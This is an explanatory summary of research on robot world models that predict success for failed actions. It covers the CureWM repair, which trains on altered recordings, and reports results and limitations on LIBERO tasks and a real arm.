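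Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a bias towards predicting success. They used a world model to predict the outcomes of action sequences that had failed in a simulator. After further training on its developers' own data, the model predicted success for 80% of 484 failures, but for only 69% of the sequences that had succeeded. The model was optimistic, but its main problem was that it hardly distinguished good actions from bad ones, with an area under the curve of 0.495.

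Xu and colleagues trace this to the training data. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit every outcome without learning what another action would have done. Suppose the gripper closes around a cup and the cup rises in every recording. A model can fit these recordings perfectly by predicting that the cup will rise whenever the arm is near it. That model will also predict a rising cup when the gripper stays open.

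Such a model can also be confident. The cup rose in every recording, so the model learns to predict little noise, and the networks of an ensemble may agree because they all learned from the same recordings. A safety filter that relies on disagreement between networks, such as UNISafe, would then let the action pass. A driving model could fail in the same way if the cars in its training data always slowed down before a sharp bend. It might predict that a car will follow the bend at any speed.

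The repair, CureWM, generates the missing alternatives. It takes a successful recording, keeps the actions up to a chosen moment and alters the rest, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too soon. It applies each alteration at several strengths and runs every altered sequence to see whether it fails. The world model then trains on its original data and the altered sequences, both those that failed and those that succeeded.

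The table compares the repaired model with the model after ordinary further training. The altered training sequences came only from the first group of tasks.

| Tasks | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
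| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

Four separately trained versions still predicted success for 30% to 43% of the failures on LIBERO-Goal. On a real arm moving a cup, Xu and colleagues compared the predicted images with recordings of success and failure. The number of failures whose predicted images looked more like success than failure fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

A comparison with ordinary failures supports their explanation. With the same number of failures per task and the same amount of training, the predicted values of successful and failed actions differed by 0.124 when the failures came from altered recordings, but by only 0.014 when they were fresh failures by the controller itself. Apparently, adding failures is not enough, and the model must be trained on different actions from the same starting point.

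The repair leaves several problems. On the training tasks, false alarms rose from 31% to 38% of successful sequences. The repair barely transferred to LIBERO-10, where the model predicts failure for almost everything, so its low optimism there doesn't show that it can detect failures. The LIBERO-Goal test also used the same kinds of alteration as the training. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of training at a time, the benefit carried over unevenly, and an unfamiliar obstacle would be a new kind of failure.

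Training on failures can also harm a model that both chooses the robot's actions and predicts their results. In a simulated kitchen, early training on failed grasps cut successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30, though longer training brought them back to 26.

CureWM also requires executing every altered sequence to learn its outcome. A robot arm may drop a cup in the process, but a car at 20 m/s would have to brake too late or steer too little on purpose. Nearly all of the examples would therefore have to come from a simulator, and the repaired model would learn how cars crash in simulation.
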